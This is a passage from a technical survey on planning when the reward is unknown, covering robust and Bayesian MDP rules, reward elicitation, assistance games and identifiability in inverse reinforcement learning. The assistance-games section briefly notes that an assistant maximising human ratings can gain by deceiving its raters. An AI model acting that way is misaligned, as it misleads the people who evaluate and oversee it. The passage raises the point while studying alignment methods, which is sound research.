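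BROIL beat two earlier methods in both expected return and CVaR. However, Brown and colleagues evaluated all the methods on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised for, so the comparison does not test whether that posterior was right.

Tail averages also depend on rare outcomes, for which data are scarce. Ruan and colleagues simulated a choice between two actions with heavy-tailed rewards, using 1,000 samples for each action. Comparing estimated percentiles identified the better action more often than comparing estimated tail averages, and the difference grew as the tails became heavier.

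### Sets of priors

A planner who cannot settle on one prior may be able to name a set of plausible ones and choose the policy whose lowest expected value over that set is highest. This is the mean-reward rule when the set contains a single prior and maximin when it contains every prior. A caterer who knows that q is between 0.45 and 0.6 should serve spicy food, which has an expected reward of at least 4.5 a day. If q could be from 0.3 to 0.5, spicy and mild food could each have an expected reward as low as 3, so plain food is best. Each prior has one mean reward, so the planner can use the maximin linear program with a set of mean rewards.

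*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) defines the set of priors through nested regions. For instance, a planner might be certain that the reward lies in a wide range and at least 80 per cent sure that it lies in a narrower one. The worst prior then puts 80 per cent of its weight on the worst reward in the narrow range and the rest on the worst reward in the wide range.

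Ruan and colleagues allow any prior within a Wasserstein distance d of a reference prior. This distance is how far, on average, rewards in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If distances between rewards are Euclidean, a policy's lowest expected value is its mean under the reference prior minus d‖f‖. Gadot and colleagues get the same penalty on concentrated visits from a single ball of rewards.

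Planners can also combine sets of priors with percentiles. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, look for a guarantee that holds under every prior in a set. If only the mean and covariance of the rewards are known, they solve the same cone program as for normal rewards, with z replaced by

κ = √((1 − ε)/ε).

At 95 per cent, κ is about 4.36, compared with a z of 1.645. Using κ instead of z lowers the best guarantee for curry and soup from 6.6 to 3.9, so knowing the shape of the distribution raises it by 2.7 a day.

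A planner who thinks the prior is close to normal loses much less. Suppose the normal prior is wrong by at most 2 percentage points about the probability of any event. Nguyen and colleagues show that a planner can then get a 95 per cent guarantee by aiming for 97 per cent under that prior, which raises z only to 1.88. Ruan and colleagues prove a similar result for a version of the Wasserstein distance. The calculation is harder if the reference prior is a list of past samples, because the program then needs whole-number variables.

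### Nominal against worst-case performance

Some planners have a best guess at the reward but no probabilities. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, call this guess the nominal reward and maximise

λ · P(π) + (1 − λ) · R(π),

where P(π) is the policy's value under the nominal reward and R(π) is its lowest value under any reward in the set. They do not ask the planner to choose λ in advance. Their algorithm finds the best policies for all values of λ, and the planner chooses from the resulting curve. If θ1 is the caterer's nominal taste, the curve runs from plain food, which earns 4 in both respects, to spicy food, which earns 10 under θ1 and guarantees nothing. Each unit of guaranteed reward that the caterer gives up adds 1.5 units under θ1.

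Xu and Mannor compute the curve with parametric linear programming when linear inequalities bound the rewards separately in each state. The number of steps can grow exponentially in theory, but they report that the method works well in practice. In a machine-maintenance problem, the policy based on nominal costs alone had a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy raised the nominal cost by about 12 per cent, to 18.76, and lowered the worst-case cost by about 12 per cent, to 25.68.

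Ruan and colleagues compared several of these approaches on random MDPs and a machine-replacement problem, using 100 to 500 sampled rewards. Their method maximises a weighted average of the mean and a percentile, each under the worst prior in a set. It performed best on the mean and on all three percentiles they tested, while pure worst-case planning did poorly in most cases. Part of this advantage is expected, because the method includes two of its competitors as special cases and they tuned its settings by cross-validation.

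### Evidence for choosing a rule

A planner needs to know the prior precisely only near a threshold where the best policy changes. With the original payoffs, the mean-reward caterer serves spicy food whenever q is above 0.4, so someone who is sure that q is at least 0.7 gains nothing from a better estimate. A planner can check whether the policy depends on the prior and the relative scale of the rewards by varying both over plausible ranges.

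When the prior is based on good records of comparable users, there is reason to plan for the average reward, especially if the planner will serve many users with independent tastes, because good and bad results then tend to offset each other. A doctor treating one patient can't rely on this offsetting and may prefer to plan for a percentile or a tail average. But strong guarantees about the prior need a lot of data. To support the claim that at least 95 per cent of guests have taste θ1, a caterer would need 59 randomly chosen guests who all have it, since a lower share would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. For 99 per cent, the caterer would need 299.

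Without such records, the planner may have to rely on bounds. Maximin is then a natural choice if results below some level are unacceptable, and regret if the main concern is missing a much better policy. The bounds need evidence too. Xu and Mannor warn that worst-case policies depend heavily on the set of rewards the bounds allow, which planners often choose ad hoc.

It may also be possible to get better information. *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, by Delage and Mannor, proposes a strategy for spending money, time or computation on actions that reduce the uncertainty.

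## Whether the planner can learn the reward

All three rules so far assume that the caterer never finds out what the guest likes. Suppose instead that the caterer sees each day's reward, perhaps from how much the guest leaves on the plate. One spicy meal then reveals the guest's taste, because it earns 10 under θ1 and nothing under θ2. One mild meal also reveals it. Plain food reveals nothing, because it earns 4 either way.

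Let q be 0.5, with γ = 0.9 as before. Serving spicy food every day is worth 50. A caterer who serves it once and then adapts gets 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100 under θ1 and 0 + 0.9 × 60 = 54 under θ2, an average of 77. Knowing the taste from the start is worth 80. Learning therefore recovers 27 of the 30 points that a caterer loses by not knowing the taste, and the other 3 reflect a 50% chance of losing 6 on the first day.

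Seeing rewards also makes advance information less valuable. Knowing the guest's taste in advance is worth 30 to a caterer who will never see a reward, but only 3 to one who sees rewards. If someone offers to reveal the guest's taste for a fee of 5, only the first caterer should accept.

### Planning over beliefs

To plan for what it will learn, a planner can treat its own belief as part of the state. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) pairs the ordinary state s with a belief b, where b(θ) is the current probability of θ, and calls the pair an information state. The Bellman equation becomes

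V(s, b) = the maximum over actions a of Σ b(θ) · r_θ(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′, b′)],

where the sum is over θ, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives once the planner has seen the next state s′ and the reward. The first term is the mean reward under the current belief. The second gives an action credit for what it reveals, since a more accurate belief leads to better choices later. If the planner sees no evidence, b′ always equals b and the equation is that of the mean-reward MDP.

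Researchers describe this problem as either a partially observable MDP (POMDP) or a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In the POMDP, the planner cannot observe θ, a part of the state that never changes. The Bayes-adaptive MDP includes the belief in the state, as above. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* notes that most work on the Bayes-adaptive model concerns unknown transitions, but that the model extends readily to unknown rewards.

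The caterer's belief is the number q, which becomes 0 or 1 after any spicy or mild meal. Starting with spicy food is worth 54 + 46q, and starting with mild food is worth 60 + 30q, so the caterer should start with mild food if q is below 0.375 and spicy food if it is above. Plain food is no longer the best choice for any q, because a plain day earns 4 but postpones a total of at least 60 by a day, which reduces its value by at least 6.

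Assuming that the planner will know θ tomorrow whatever it does today is a safe shortcut only when its actions do not affect what it learns. At q = 0.35, this assumption makes plain food look best, at 4 + 0.9 × 74 = 70.6, compared with 70.5 for mild food and 70.1 for spicy. But the caterer learns nothing from the plain meal, so it repeats the same calculation the next day and serves plain food forever, for a total of 40. Starting with mild food is actually worth 70.5.

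Exact planning is feasible if there are few possible beliefs. In the small random MDPs of Chan and colleagues, three of the ten states have an unknown reward with four possible values. A planner that sees rewards learns each value the first time it leaves that state. Each of the three rewards is therefore either unknown or equal to one of four numbers, which gives 5³ = 125 beliefs and at most 1,250 information states. If all ten states had such a reward, there would be nearly 100 million information states. Noisy rewards add even more possible beliefs, because each observation then shifts the belief without revealing the true reward.

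Planners therefore use approximations. One method in the survey draws a single model from the current belief, plans as if that model were true, and draws again later. At q = 0.5 the caterer would start with spicy or mild food, each with probability 0.5, for an average of 76, only 1 less than the best plan. But this method never takes an action purely for information, so the caterer would never serve a dish that was suboptimal under every taste, even if it revealed the guest's allergies.

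*Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) directly estimates the value of the information each action provides, but looks only one step ahead. It describes the actual value of information as the most challenging problem for future work. Another method, described in the survey, adds a bonus to actions whose reward is uncertain under the current belief. At q = 0.35, the standard deviation of the day's reward is about 4.8 for spicy food, 2.9 for mild and 0 for plain. A bonus of one tenth of the standard deviation raises mild food's score to about 4.2, above the other two dishes, so the caterer does not serve plain food forever.

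Sometimes the best plan is not to learn the reward. If plain food were worth 9 under both tastes and q were 0.4, serving plain food every day would be worth 90. Trying spicy food first would be worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 81 = 88.6. The caterer should stick to plain food, even though there is a 40 per cent chance that the guest prefers spicy.

### Seeing rewards under maximin

For a maximin planner, the benefit of seeing rewards depends on the shape of the reward set. In Grand-Clément's example with two actions, one of which always earns 1 and the other 0, a planner that cannot see its rewards can guarantee only 5 in expectation. A planner that saw its first reward could choose its first action by coin toss, then repeat it if it earned 1 and switch if it earned 0, which guarantees 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 in expectation.

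The caterer gains in the same way. Serving mild food on the first day and then adapting is worth 0 + 90 = 90 under θ1 and 6 + 54 = 60 under θ2. This raises the guarantee from 40 to 60, the highest possible, because even a caterer who knew the true reward from the start could get only 60 under θ2.

Now suppose the set also contains every blend of the two rewards, so a guest may value spicy food at 10q a day and mild food at 6(1 − q), for any q from 0 to 1. Here q describes the guest's actual taste, not a probability. If q is 0.36, spicy food earns 3.6 a day, mild food 3.84 and plain food 4. Even a caterer who knew this from the start could get no more than 40, so seeing rewards cannot raise the guarantee above 40.

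Grand-Clément's general argument uses strong duality. A planner that sees rewards can do at least as well as one that doesn't, but no better than one that learns the true reward in advance. Its guarantee therefore lies between the value when the planner moves first and the value when the adversary moves first. For a convex compact set of rewards, these values are equal, so seeing rewards cannot improve the guarantee, and a stationary policy that ignores past rewards is optimal. For the caterer's two separate tastes, the values are 40 and 60, so learning could raise the guarantee above 40.

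When the caterer could not see rewards, adding the blends changed no policy's guarantee. When rewards are visible, the blends are new kinds of guest, and including them makes the caterer stop experimenting. At q = 0.36, any meal other than plain food earns less than 4, so the maximin caterer must serve plain food every day and never learns anything. Serving a mild meal first would lower the guarantee only from 40 to 39.6 and would lead to a total of 90 under θ1 and 60 under θ2, an exchange most people would probably accept. Whether to include the blends in worst-case planning with visible rewards therefore depends on whether the intermediate tastes are real possibilities.

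The caterer who minimizes regret also gains a great deal from seeing the rewards. With two possible tastes, the caterer does best by serving a spicy first meal with probability 0.625 and a mild one otherwise, which limits the expected regret to 3.75 under either taste.

| Rule | Measure | Rewards hidden | Rewards seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, q = 0.5 | Expected value | 50 | 77 |
| Maximin, two tastes | Guaranteed value | 40 | 60 |
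| Maximin, all blends | Guaranteed value | 40 | 40 |
| Minimax regret, two tastes | Largest regret | 36 | 3.75 |

### Asking about the reward

Many planners never see a reward, and others would lose too much reward by experimenting, but they may be able to ask someone who knows θ. Regan and Boutilier (2009) use bound queries, which ask whether the reward r(s, a) is at least some number b. The person doesn't have to put a number on their preferences, because a standard technique from decision analysis turns the question into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. The planner has an upper and a lower bound for each reward and sets b halfway between them, so either answer halves the interval. It can ask about any state and action without trying them, so unlike the caterer it gives up no reward to learn.

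Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. Under "halve largest gap", the planner asks about the state-action pair whose reward has the widest interval. Under "current solution", it multiplies the width of each pair's interval by how often the minimax-regret policy, or the rival policy that causes its largest regret, takes that action in that state, then asks about the pair with the highest product.

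For example, suppose plain food is worth 4 a day, spicy food is worth between 0 and 10, and liver is worth between −20 and 3. Liver has the widest interval, so the caterer asks about it under the first rule, although liver is worth less than plain food whatever the answer. Neither the caterer's policy nor the rival policy includes liver, so the caterer asks under the second rule whether spicy food is worth at least 5. If it is, the caterer can serve spicy food every day with no regret, without knowing its exact value or anything more about liver.

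The first experiment used 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With minimax-regret policies and the current-solution rule, the largest possible regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The planner then had a provably optimal policy, although the reward intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total length. It had asked nothing about most state-action pairs and up to eight questions about a few important ones. The halve-largest-gap rule learned more about the reward, cutting the total length to 15.6 per cent, but reduced regret more slowly.

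Regan and Boutilier also tried the current-solution rule with maximin policies. The regret-based questions led to better guarantees even when measured by maximin value, except at the very start.

Their second problem, assigning computing resources to two servers, had 90 states and 10 actions. To answer a question, a server must run a computationally heavy optimisation and simulation. After 200 questions, both the largest possible regret and the actual loss were almost zero. The planner had asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 state-action pairs on average, compared with 68 per cent when it used maximin policies with the same query rule. In both experiments the answers came from the simulated true reward and were always correct. People make mistakes, and a single wrong answer to a bound query can permanently exclude the true reward.

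### Later query methods

Structure in the reward can reduce the number of questions the planner has to ask. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, developed query rules for rewards that are sums of parts, such as one for each feature of the state. An answer about one part applies to every state that shares it.

Other researchers replaced questions about bounds with comparisons, which people may find easier to answer. Interactive value iteration, which Paul Weng and Bruno Zanuttini introduced in 2013, starts with the order of the possible reward levels but not their sizes. A user might have to say whether receiving the lowest and the highest reward once each is as good as receiving the middle one twice. The planner represents each option by how much of each reward level it brings. A small linear program then checks whether earlier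 answers already imply which option is better, and the user gets a new question only if they don't.

*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* improves this method in three ways. The planner first collects all the options in each state, since one may beat the rest without a question. It then asks the question that divides a sample of 5,000 possible rewards most evenly. Finally, it tolerates small errors in early rounds, when precise comparisons matter little. On a computing-resources problem with 90 states and 10 actions, the first change reduced the average number of questions from 188.65 to 108.9, the second to 86.9 and the third to 66.3. These counts don't show that comparisons need fewer questions than bound queries, because the two methods start from different knowledge. On random MDPs, the number of questions grew slowly with the number of states but much faster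 with the number of reward levels.

*Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, 2016) approximates the set of nondominated policies, which is the same for every user, before asking any questions. It then uses comparisons to find the best policy for a particular user. On MDPs with 128 states and three reward dimensions, this took about 16 questions, compared with 42 for the original interactive value iteration, with nearly the same error. But the preparation took about 52 minutes, and the search for each user took almost four minutes instead of seven seconds. The method is therefore useful when saving people's time matters much more than saving computing time. With four reward dimensions, both methods had much larger errors.

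*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) moved from single rewards to whole reward functions. The program selects several candidates whose comparison should reveal the most about the true reward, and the designer chooses between them. The program treats this choice as noisy evidence, so one mistaken answer makes the true reward less probable without ruling it out.

Most of these experiments count questions without comparing the reward lost by asking them with the value of the answers. In Regan and Boutilier's random MDPs, the planner had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest mainly to prove that the policy was nearly optimal. A planner whose largest possible regret is δ can gain at most δ from all further information, so it should stop when asking one more question would lose more than δ in reward. It may be right to stop earlier, because δ is a worst-case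 bound.

A Bayesian planner can treat a question as one more action with its own penalty. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes a planner that proposes the action it estimates to be best and asks for confirmation, then proposes another if the answer is no. It chooses between asking and acting by comparing expected losses, using the simplifying assumption that the next action will resolve all uncertainty. This assumption ignores cases where several questions are useful together but none is useful alone.

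### Assistance games

Instead of only answering questions, a person who knows θ can act in the same environment as a machine that doesn't know θ, with both receiving the same reward r_θ. This setup is called an assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to two papers that called it a "hidden-goal MDP" (2014) and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (2016). Like the URMDP of Chan and colleagues, their definition has a joint prior over starting states and reward parameters, but it gives the two players separate sets of actions. The machine's policy can depend on everything that both players have done.

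If the person's policy is fixed, the machine faces a POMDP in which θ is hidden and the person's actions are evidence about it. But the person can also adapt, choosing actions to inform the machine. Suppose the guest picks a drink before the first meal. Tea is worth 2 and juice 1 under both tastes, and q is 0.5. A guest who considers only the drink always takes tea, so the caterer learns nothing from the choice. If the caterer sees rewards after each meal, the total is 2 + 77 = 79. If guests with taste θ1 take juice instead, and the caterer understands why, the caterer gets the first meal right. The drink is then worth 1.5 on average, and the total rises to 81.5.

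The gain depends on both players agreeing which drink stands for which taste. If the caterer reads the signal backwards, the first meal earns nothing under either taste and the total falls to 73.5. The rewards don't determine the convention, so players who cannot talk beforehand must find another way to arrive at the same one.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how two players can learn such a convention over many rounds. In each round, the person sees the current θ and acts, the machine responds to that action without seeing θ, and both then see the reward. Unlike in a URMDP, θ can change from round to round, though past play must not influence it.

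Comparing all pairs of policies quickly becomes impractical. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ ways for the person to act and 5⁵ ways for the machine to respond, or about 30 billion pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid comparing every pair by treating each action and its response as an option that the machine makes available to the person. Adding an option helps less when there are already many good ones. Functions with diminishing returns like this are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can approximately maximise them.

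The resulting algorithms are the first efficient ones for repeated assistance games with a proven guarantee. Over T rounds, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand which of the machine's policies each sequence of the person's actions maps to, the total shortfall grows only as about √T. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

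This is a strong result about what two cooperating programs can do, but real people are unlikely to behave as it requires. The person's algorithm repeatedly computes a plan for both players from all past preferences, follows its own half, and changes the plan rarely enough for the machine to keep up.

Planning over beliefs is another obstacle when the game has many steps. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that even after an exponential reduction in complexity, such planning remains too slow for a robot to do while helping someone. The paper gives an exact solution for games in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, as the choice of drink does for the caterer.

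Laidlaw and colleagues instead looked for a good approximate solution to a much larger game. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier studies used fewer than 20. Each correct change to a block earns a reward of 1, and each incorrect change earns −1.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, mostly learned to do nothing. Early in training most of its changes were wrong, so the clearest lesson was that building loses reward. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next actions, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose what to do. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated person on houses that were not in the training data:

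| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a separate study with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

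Laidlaw and colleagues see assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training AI assistants on people's ratings of their answers. An assistant that maximises ratings can gain by deceiving the raters. In an assistance game the reward depends on θ itself, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving the person, and it can benefit from asking questions to reduce its uncertainty about θ.

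This argument assumes that the assistant interprets the person correctly. Suppose the caterer sees no rewards, and the guest drinks tea out of habit. A caterer who takes tea as a sign of taste θ2 serves mild food every day, for an average of 30 at q = 0.5. A caterer who ignores the drink serves spicy food, for an average of 50. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a robot that modelled a systematically biased person as merely noisy likewise sometimes did worse than one that kept its prior.

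## Why an optimal policy can reveal little about the reward

Optimal behaviour is evidence about θ only if another value of θ would have led to different behaviour, and often it would not have. An observer inferring someone's goals might still hope that the person acts optimally, because a mistake can suggest a goal the person does not have, whereas every action of an optimal planner serves the true reward. Chan and colleagues expected perfectly rational behaviour to be the most informative kind and were surprised when their simulations showed otherwise.

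### Measuring what a policy reveals

Suppose the observer knows the dynamics, the prior and the planner d, and sees the whole policy d(θ). Suppose also that the starting state is independent of θ. This is the best case for the observer, because watching a few actions cannot reveal more about θ than seeing the policy that produced them.

Before seeing the policy, the observer has an uncertainty equal to the entropy of the prior:

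H(θ) = Σ p(θ) · log(1/p(θ)), summed over θ.

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Two equally likely parameters have an entropy of 1 bit, three have log 3 = 1.585 bits, and 64 have 6 bits. Once the observer has seen the policy, Bayes' rule gives new probabilities for the parameters. Let H(θ | d(θ)) be the entropy that remains, averaged over the policies the planner might return. The reduction is the mutual information between the parameter and the policy:

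I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ)).

Chan and colleagues measure an observer's error by the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer assigns to the true parameter. Even a perfect Bayesian observer has an average log loss of H(θ | d(θ)), so no inference method can improve on the prior's average log loss by more than the mutual information between θ and d(θ).

Now give the caterer's guest a third possible taste, θ3, and make all three tastes equally likely.

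| Dish | Reward under θ1 | Reward under θ2 | Reward under θ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Mild | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Plain | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An informed caterer serves spicy food under θ1 and θ3, and mild food under θ2. If the observer sees mild food, which happens a third of the time, no uncertainty is left. If the observer sees spicy food, θ1 and θ3 are still equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining entropy is two thirds of a bit, so the caterer's policy reveals 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

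### Two limits on what behaviour can reveal

The mutual information is at most H(θ), because the observer cannot lose more uncertainty than it had. H(θ) is in turn at most log|Θ|, and equals it only if all parameters are equally likely. If the prior puts 0.9 on one taste and 0.1 on another, the entropy is only 0.47 bits. This observer is already nearly sure of the taste, so it can learn at most 0.47 bits on average from any behaviour.

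The number of policies sets another limit. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the entropy of the policy minus the entropy of the policy once θ is known. The planner returns one particular policy for each θ, which makes the subtracted term zero and leaves

I(θ; d(θ)) = H(d(θ)).

An MDP has |A|^|S| stationary deterministic policies, and the entropy of a choice among them is at most |S| log|A|. For planners that return such policies, Chan and colleagues combine the two limits into one bound:

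I(θ; d(θ)) ≤ min(log|Θ|, |S| log|A|).

Their small random MDPs have 64 parameters and 1,024 deterministic policies, so identifying the parameter takes at most 6 bits and a policy can reveal at most 10. In principle, every parameter could have its own policy. The number of policies matters more when the observer wants to know the reward in detail. If each of the caterer's three dishes could be worth any of 100 amounts, an observer would need about 20 bits to identify all three rewards. A caterer who always serves the same dish can reveal at most 1.585 of those bits.

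### Not knowing θ and not needing it

An uninformed caterer plans with the mean rewards, which are 10 for spicy food, 2 for mild and 4 for plain. This caterer serves spicy food whatever the guest's taste is, so the policy reveals 0 bits. The result would be the same on any other menu. An uninformed planner's policy can depend on θ only through the evidence e that the planner has received, and a standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

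I(θ; π) ≤ I(θ; e).

With no evidence, the right-hand side is zero, however rational the planner is.

A caterer who sees rewards does get evidence. The best plan is to start with spicy food, which earns 10, 0 or 20 and so identifies the taste, and then serve the guest's favourite dish. From the second day on, an observer who sees the menus but not the rewards has learned 0.918 bits. The caterer has all 1.585 bits by then, but serves the same dish under θ1 and θ3 because it is the guest's favourite in both cases.

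An informed planner can also reveal little about the reward, because its optimal policies divide Θ into groups of parameters that share a policy. The observer learns only which group contains the true parameter. Within that group, the parameters keep the relative odds they had under the prior. If all parameters are in one group, the observer learns nothing.

Something close to this happened in a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, in which a car had to merge into a lane and the observer did not know which of four weights the driver gave to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead, the longest horizon they tested, merged in much the same way under all four weights. The observer gained an estimated 0.004 nats of a possible 1.386. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

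The observer's options depend on why the information is missing. A caterer who has the information may treat θ1 and θ3 differently when given a new menu, but if the caterer does not have it, the observer cannot learn it by changing the menu.

### A rational planner that reveals nothing

Chan and colleagues prove that the gap between a rational planner and a more informative one can be as large as the bound allows, for any number of states and actions. Let N = |A|^|S| be the number of deterministic policies, and let θ be equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N. One action, a*, earns θ in every state, and all other actions earn 0.

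Since θ is always positive, a rational planner takes a* everywhere. It returns the same policy for every θ, so H(d(θ)) = 0 and the mutual information is zero.

Suppose the N policies are numbered from 1 to N and a planner returns policy number θ. An observer with the same list can look up the policy's number, which is θ. No entropy remains, so this planner reveals log N = |S| log|A| bits, the most any deterministic planner can reveal. With ten states and two actions, it reveals 10 bits, while the rational planner reveals none.

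The second planner encodes the reward in its policy and gives up a lot of reward to do so. Across all the policies on the list, each action appears equally often in each state, so this planner takes the rewarded action in only one case out of |A|. Chan and colleagues call this kind of irrationality contrived. Their proof shows that the policy with the most reward may be the least informative, but it is no evidence that the mistakes people actually make are informative.

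### The objection from scale

A critic could reply that the example contains nothing worth learning, because the parameter only sets the units of reward. The N reward functions are all multiples of one another, so they share their optimal policies in every environment.

This objection can be stated in terms from Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They call an ambiguity "representational" if it concerns only the scale of the reward or a constant added to it, and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. An ambiguity is "experimental" if two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere but share an optimal policy in the environment the observer has seen. To remove representational ambiguity, they rescale every reward so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 become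 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The rescaling makes all N rewards in the proposition identical, so an observer who sees a* already knows everything that could affect a rational planner's choices.

The objection holds for this example, but a small change answers it whenever there are at least three actions. Let a* earn 1 in every state, let another action b earn θ/(N + 1), and let the rest earn 0. The rewards now differ even after rescaling, because b's reward lies at a different point between the lowest and highest rewards for each θ. a* is still the best action in every state, so the rational planner still reveals nothing, while the planner with the numbered list still reveals log N bits.

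The caterer's θ1 and θ3 differ in the same way. Plain food lies 40 per cent of the way from the worst dish to the best under θ1, but only 20 per cent under θ3. The objection does succeed, however, when there is one state and two actions. Apart from scale and an added constant, the reward can then only make one action better, the other better, or the two equal, and a rational planner's choice between unequal actions shows which is better.

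The reward's scale can still matter, for example to a planner who averages over the prior. But a person's optimal behaviour cannot reveal that scale if everything they care about is measured in the same unknown unit.

### Sets of rewards that fit the same behaviour

Ambiguity of this kind has been familiar since the early days of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For a reward R that depends only on the state, Amin and Singh restate the condition as

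(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, P_π is the matrix under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore requires that no action lead, on average, to states with a higher value than the policy's own action does.

These conditions are linear in R, so the rewards that meet them and lie within fixed bounds form a polytope. It always contains R = 0, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell called this multiplicity of solutions "degeneracy" and suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as much as possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 20 and a caterer serves spicy food, this rule assigns the guest a value of 20 for spicy food and 0 for the other dishes. But a guest with taste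 θ1 values plain food at 4. The caterer's behaviour fits many other rewards just as well as the one the rule selects.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the polytope of visitation frequencies to describe the set of rewards that make a policy optimal. Each corner of the polytope corresponds to a policy, and the rewards under which that policy is optimal form a cone. The paper normalises the rewards to fix their scale, but the cone still contains the useless reward that values every state-action pair equally.

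Further demonstrators add further inequalities, so they can only shrink the set. Even a poor demonstrator can help if the observer knows an upper bound on how much value the demonstrator loses. Suppose an apprentice serves plain food every day, and the observer knows that this reduces the guest's value by at most 7 a day. Plain food loses 6 a day under θ1 and 16 under θ3, so θ3 is impossible. The useful information here is in the bound, so the observer could have ruled out θ3 without watching the apprentice.

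With several states, there is also an ambiguity called reward shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, all the added terms cancel except one:

Σ γᵗ · (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀), summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change. For example, let Φ be 10 at home and 0 at work, with γ = 0.9. Going home then adds 9 to the reward, leaving home subtracts 10, and each step of staying home subtracts 1. Someone who reads these numbers as preferences might conclude that the person dislikes staying at home, although the additions do not affect any decision.

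Even a person who revealed the strength of each preference would leave this ambiguity in place. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a planner that maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities. This entropy-regularised planner takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often. Suppose the observer knows λ and every probability exactly. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, the reward

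r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′), summed over next states s′,

leads to exactly the observed policy, and that no other rewards do. The function v is the planner's value function, which the observer cannot see. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the result as identification up to a state-dependent potential. Cao and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fact that an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and behaviour in one environment does not separate the two.

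### When copying is enough

An observer who wants to act for the same person in the same environment can copy an informed planner's policy. A new caterer who copies the old one gets the full reward, 100 from a guest with taste θ1 or 200 from a guest with taste θ3, without learning which taste the guest has.

Copying past behaviour fails when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026) give an example from economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so past behaviour reveals little about what people would do under a low tax. Economists therefore estimated the preferences behind car owners' choices and used them to simulate choices under other tax rates.

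Chan and colleagues construct a case where changing the dynamics makes the exact value of θ matter. It has two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, a1 and a2, and θ is a whole number from 1 to |Θ|. Arriving in s1 earns θ, while arriving in s2 earns 0 after a1 and −1 after a2. Under the original dynamics, a1 always leads to s1 and a2 always leads to s2, so a rational person always takes a1 and reveals nothing about θ.

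The new dynamics come in |Θ| versions, numbered by i. In all of them, a1 leads to s2 and earns 0. Action a2 leads to s1 with probability 2/(2i + 1) and to s2 otherwise, so its expected reward is

2θ/(2i + 1) − (2i − 1)/(2i + 1) = (2θ − 2i + 1)/(2i + 1).

This is positive if θ is at least i, and negative if θ is smaller. Neither action affects later opportunities, because both work the same way from either state. The person should therefore take a2 exactly when θ ≥ i. With four possible parameters, the expected reward of a2 is as follows:

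| Version | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
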